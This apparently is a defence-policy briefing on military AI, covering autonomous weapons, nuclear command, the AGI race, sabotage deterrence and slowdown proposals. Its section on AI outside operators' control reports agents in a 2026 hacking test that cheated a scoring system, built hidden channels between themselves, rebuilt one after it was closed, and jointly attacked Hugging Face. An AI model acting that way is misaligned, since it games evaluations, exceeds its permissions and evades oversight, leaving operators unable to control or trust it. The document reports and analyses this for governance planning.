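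States that want a treaty could write one elsewhere, as they did for landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. The United States, Russia and China have joined neither treaty. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states have left the landmine treaty because they fear a Russian attack, which suggests that states may abandon a ban on a useful weapon when they feel threatened by a neighbour.

A planner should assume that no binding global rule will apply before 2028, and that allies may follow different rules after that. Software that can require human approval, or limit a weapon to a set area and time, would let a force adapt to whatever its government signs. Ministers would still have to decide the settings in the meantime.

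### Who answers for a mistake

If a commander releases a system that identifies targets correctly 99 per cent of the time, and it makes 500 attacks, about five will hit the wrong target. Somebody accepted that error rate without choosing which attacks would go wrong. It might have been the engineer who tuned the software, the official who approved it or the officer who launched it.

The state remains responsible under international law for what its forces do. Convicting an individual of a war crime is much harder, because prosecutors generally must prove intent and a genuine malfunction involves none. The UK Ministry of Defence lists accountability and attribution among the new legal problems of autonomous systems in FOEs 2040. It also expects the volume of evidence to overwhelm the bodies that have to reach timely rulings.

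Defenders of the existing rules compare an officer who launches an autonomous weapon with one who orders an artillery barrage. Neither officer controls where every shell or drone lands, and both are responsible for a reckless decision to fire. The comparison works for a weapon whose behaviour is well understood, but less well for one that gets new software every month, because each update can change how the weapon behaves.

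Keeping a person in charge doesn't guarantee accountability. In 1988, the crew of a US warship decided to fire on an Iranian airliner. Eight years later, the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the victims' families without accepting legal liability, and nobody was punished. An autonomous system could record what its sensors detected and which rule it applied, if the buyer insists on it. Ministers could close much of the accountability gap by requiring a named official to accept the expected error rate in writing before each new use.

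### Human control of nuclear weapons

Several nuclear-armed states have promised to keep people in control of nuclear use, but the promises differ in scope. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France committed to keeping humans in control of all actions "critical to informing and executing" a decision to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed the need for human control over the decision itself.

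The American and Chinese wording does not rule out using AI in the earlier steps, such as detecting a launch and judging whether it is real. A president with ten minutes and one machine-written assessment is formally in control but can do little to question that assessment. Experiments in which language models escalated simulated crises add to the concern, though they don't show how a real warning system would behave.

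A minority of analysts want more automation. In 2019 Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued in *America Needs a "Dead Hand"* that new missiles were leaving American leaders too little time to respond, and that an automated system might have to order retaliation. If an enemy knows that retaliation will follow even if it kills the leadership, it has less reason to strike first, and leaders have less reason to launch on an uncertain warning. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter for this purpose in the 1980s, but by most accounts officers in a bunker still had to trigger the launch.

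In Britain, each prime minister writes sealed instructions for the commanders of the missile submarines to open if an attack destroys the government, so a person rather than a machine decides whether to retaliate. For a country whose submarines are likely to survive an attack, automatic retaliation would add very little deterrence and create a risk of retaliating because of a false alarm.

None of these promises is a treaty, and no inspector checks the software. A defence planner should ask whether the British commitment covers every AI tool that supplies warning or intelligence to the people who advise the prime minister, and who has the authority to remove such a tool.

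### Whether to race for AGI

Two RAND researchers, Jim Mitre and Joel Predd, set out what governments would have to worry about in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025):

1. **Wonder weapons.** AGI might give one country a sudden decisive advantage, such as a cyberattack that disables an enemy's ability to retaliate.
2. **Shifts in power.** It might change the balance between countries more slowly, through their economies, armed forces and societies.
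3. **Weapons of mass destruction.** It might help people without expert training to make them.
4. **Artificial entities with agency.** AI systems might act on aims of their own and escape human control.
5. **Instability.** The race for AGI might cause a war, even if nobody ever builds it.

The list is useful because a policy that reduces one danger can increase another. A government that hurries to avoid falling behind has less time to test whether its systems are controllable, and gives its rivals a reason to hurry too. If a government shares its best models with allies to spread the benefits, more people could misuse them.

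The case for racing to build AGI is that a country that comes second may never catch up. If the first country to build it could disarm the others, a democracy would be unwise to let an authoritarian rival get there first. A country with a long lead could also slow down near the end and test its systems properly, but this is a reason to race only if the leader would actually do so. If a rival is close behind, each side will be tempted to skip the tests, and a system that escapes control could harm both. Black likewise warns that an escalating race for AGI threatens international peace, and recommends using both hard and soft power to manage the competition.

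President Trump has made winning the AI race against China a national priority, according to the Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). In September Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. Reuters reported that in November he told reporters he didn't mind guardrails that kept the United States from falling far behind China. But he then told foreign leaders that his government opposed "any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg.

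China's official statements favour cooperation. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a world organisation for AI. In November 2026 the Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, published an essay warning that leading models already showed signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. The essay shows that senior party circles take the danger seriously enough to publish a warning about it, but it does not commit the government to anything. Chinese companies are still trying to catch up with American ones.

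### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a way to stop the race without requiring rivals to trust each other. They expect that if one state tried to gain sole control of superintelligence, its rivals would sabotage the project. The rivals might begin with spying and covert cyberattacks and, in the extreme case, bomb the data centres. If every state expects this, none has much to gain from trying. The three call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. They also recommend building data centres away from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people.

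A simple calculation shows what the idea depends on. Let p be a government's estimate of the chance that its rival is about to gain an unbeatable lead, s the chance that sabotage would prevent it, and r the chance that sabotage would start a major war. If the government considers the lead and the war equally bad, sabotage is worthwhile when:

p × s > r

If sabotage works half the time and carries a 10 per cent risk of war, the government should act once p is above 20 per cent. That threshold rises to 50 per cent if sabotage works only one time in five.

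Critics doubt that governments could estimate any of these numbers. In *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025), Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney argued that states could not reliably tell when a rival had crossed the line, or count on sabotage to stop it. Developers can keep copies of a model in several places. Better algorithms have also driven much recent progress, and satellite photographs of data centres would not reveal them. Three other RAND researchers, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, questioned the comparison with nuclear deterrence. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack that everyone can see, whereas a saboteur has to strike first, based on an intelligence estimate.

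Hendrycks and his co-authors reasonably answer that frightened governments would consider sabotage even if no one had written a theory about it, and that clear warnings and agreed limits would therefore be safer than improvisation. This argument supports hotlines and inspections more than it supports relying on the threat of sabotage. No government has publicly adopted the scheme, but a planner still has to ask whether the state would defend private data centres as military assets, and what it would do if a rival attacked one.

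### Agreeing to go slower

Several proposals in 2026 aimed to slow AI development by agreement. In July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the US government to support an international effort on tools that could deliberately pace automated AI research. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made more detailed proposals in a November essay. They included risk assessments, testing and independent evaluators, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*. Amodei opposed a general pause, but he wanted governments to have the power to block risky training, and companies to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to build the next one.

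Such a wait would give testers time, but its effect on a company's lead depends on whether competitors wait too. If a company is six months ahead of a foreign rival that ignores the rule, one 90-day wait uses up half its lead and a second removes it. If the rival waits as well, the lead stays the same and both get three more months of testing per model. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would shape the rules to keep out competitors. That is a fair worry about any scheme that a leading company designs, and a reason for governments to write the tests.

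The UK wants the G20, the group of the largest economies, to agree a "Manchester Compact" under its presidency in 2027. In 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed four guardrails:

- People can tell when AI is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
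- AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Burnham relied on a letter from the UK AI Security Institute. The institute believed, though it was "highly uncertain", that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it. It also said there was no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

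The G20 has some advantages as a forum because the United States, China, Russia and India all belong to it. *The G20's Quiet Rebuttal to the AI Arms Race* (Turobov, 2025) reports that an analysis of 71 official G20 documents from 2016 to 2024 found no language of race or rivalry about AI. That is weak evidence of restraint, because diplomats draft such texts to be agreeable, and the same countries' companies and armed forces were competing throughout that period. At the 2025 summit, Indian Prime Minister Narendra Modi proposed a global AI compact with effective human oversight, according to *India's message clear, trade should be trusted* (Mohan, 2025). The United States boycotted that summit and declined to join its declaration, according to the Atlantic Council's *The G20 is moving forward on global AI governance*.

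American participation will probably decide whether the compact matters. The UK has some access in Washington. In September, Burnham announced a partnership with the United States to protect critical infrastructure with AI, according to Diena.lt's *Andy Burnhamas*. But a country that relies on American models has little leverage over how fast American companies develop them.

Timing is also a weakness, because the leaders will not meet until 27 and 28 November 2027, a year after Burnham's announcement. If the length of tasks that AI can do doubles every four months, it will be eight times greater by then. Some forecasters expect AI to replace the best human researchers before the summit. Burnham conceded that the world could not wait that long to act, and the institute plans to publish draft standards well before the summit.

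None of the four guardrails mentions armed forces. If the compact exempts military systems, governments could continue the most dangerous work in secret. If it covers them, the UK would have to let outsiders examine some of its classified projects. Before it signs long-term contracts, the Ministry of Defence should find out whether ministers intend the compact to cover military systems.

### AI outside its operators' control

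Defence ministries normally plan for enemies and accidents. An AI system that pursues its own course against its operators' wishes is neither, and until 2026 most of the evidence for such systems came from small experiments.

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing whether its models could find and exploit security flaws, with some of the usual safeguards reduced. The company meant the agents to work separately, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Many agents had concluded that their tasks were impossible and looked for ways to cheat the scoring system. This led to an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in which around 700 agents took part, as Shivam explains in *How OpenAI's AI agents found a way to coordinate*.

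METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives the most detailed outside account. The investigators found that agents assigned work to one another, and that some accepted failure at their own tasks for the sake of the group. OpenAI shut down a channel between agents at the start of July, but the agents had built another by 8 July.

The incident shows that agents can coordinate a real attack that nobody ordered, and that a leading company can be slow to notice. In May, METR had already documented 44 cases across four companies in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Companies reported these cases voluntarily, so the count can't be used to estimate how often agents do this.

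The breach does not show that the agents wanted power or meant to harm anyone. They were doing a hacking test, and cheating was a shortcut to a good score. They also depended on OpenAI's computers, so the company could presumably stop them once it understood what was happening. An AI that had copied itself to computers around the world would be far harder to stop. OpenAI stressed that the test conditions did not resemble its normal products, according to Avcioglu (2026), in *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach ‘warning shot’ over autonomous AI agents*.

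OpenAI set the terms of the investigation, restricted it to the week of the attack and let the three researchers into its offices for only a few days, as The Indian Express reports in *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*. The records were too large to read by hand, so the researchers relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, to analyse them. They noticed no lies in its work but were not confident they would have detected any, according to Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026).

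Experts disagree about what to conclude. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, felt the incident was more than halfway to a full AI takeover and doubted that another warning would come in time. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor had argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that ordinary safety engineering, such as limiting what a system can reach, can keep AI under control. The Hugging Face case partly supports both views. Better isolation might well have prevented the attack, but OpenAI knew about isolation and still failed to achieve it.

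A defence ministry can prepare without deciding who is right, because the same plan would help against a criminal's AI or a faulty military one. It could start with the delay between an attack and its explanation. The agents attacked Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July, but OpenAI did not notice suspicious activity until 19 July, and it told Hugging Face the next day. If the target had been a foreign defence ministry, that government would have spent up to nine days facing what looked like an American attack that nobody in Washington could explain.

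A basic plan would include a quick way to tell other governments that an attack was unintended, and rules on what evidence to share. It would also specify who may order a private data centre to shut down, and give investigators tools that do not depend on the suspect model. In the United States, members of Congress have proposed an AI Kill Switch Act to create such a shutdown power.

More drastic measures are a poor substitute for early action. Michael Vermeer of RAND examined options for fighting an AI that had spread worldwide, including shutting down the internet and detonating nuclear weapons in space to destroy electronics. He found them either unlikely to work or enormously destructive. Defence planners can reasonably prepare for a contained escape now and leave the worldwide case mainly to those who can prevent it.

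### What the British studies ask and leave out

Readers can judge GST 7 and FOEs 2040 by which of these questions each raises for ministers, though nobody should expect either study to answer them. The table covers FOEs 2040 and the passages of GST 7 on AI and on conflict.

| Question | What GST 7 raises | What FOEs 2040 raises | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons | Governments will take different positions on automation | Swarms and AI advice could outrun human control of escalation | Which attacks the UK should refuse to delegate |
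| Errors | Regulation falls behind AI | Accountability and compliance with the law of war | Who should accept a known error rate |
| Nuclear weapons | The need for a new system to manage several nuclear powers | Arms control that limits technology as well as numbers | Whether AI may supply warning and assessment |
| AGI competition | Unrestricted competition could create global risks | Ambiguous arms races, and uneven adoption of superintelligence | Whether to race, sabotage or slow down |
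| Loss of control | People who manipulate AI or teach it biases | Poisoned data, sabotage and attacks on AI | AI that acts against its operators without an attacker |

The gap in the last row is the most serious. In both studies, AI goes wrong mainly because its data are poor or because someone interferes with it. FOEs 2040 comes closest to the larger problem in a picture caption, where superintelligence challenges human control. It also notes that civilian AI agents may produce effects that look like preparations for an attack. This describes the diplomatic danger in the Hugging Face case well, but FOEs 2040 doesn't consider that the agents' owners might not have expected those effects either.

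The ministry's study and the government's policy differ on international rules. *GST 7* presents collaboration on safe AI as a way to build trust between rival powers, though it expects political tensions to limit any agreement on military uses. In March 2026 the ministry went further in FOEs 2040, which lists a world where states respect international law and create norms for new technology as a high-impact, low-probability outcome. Eight months later the prime minister made such norms a main aim of the G20 presidency. Burnham also declared that people must always retain control of AI, while FOEs 2040 allows that they may leave the loop altogether in some circumstances if AI verifiably outperforms them. Force designers writing requirements for 2040 need ministers to say which assumptions to use.
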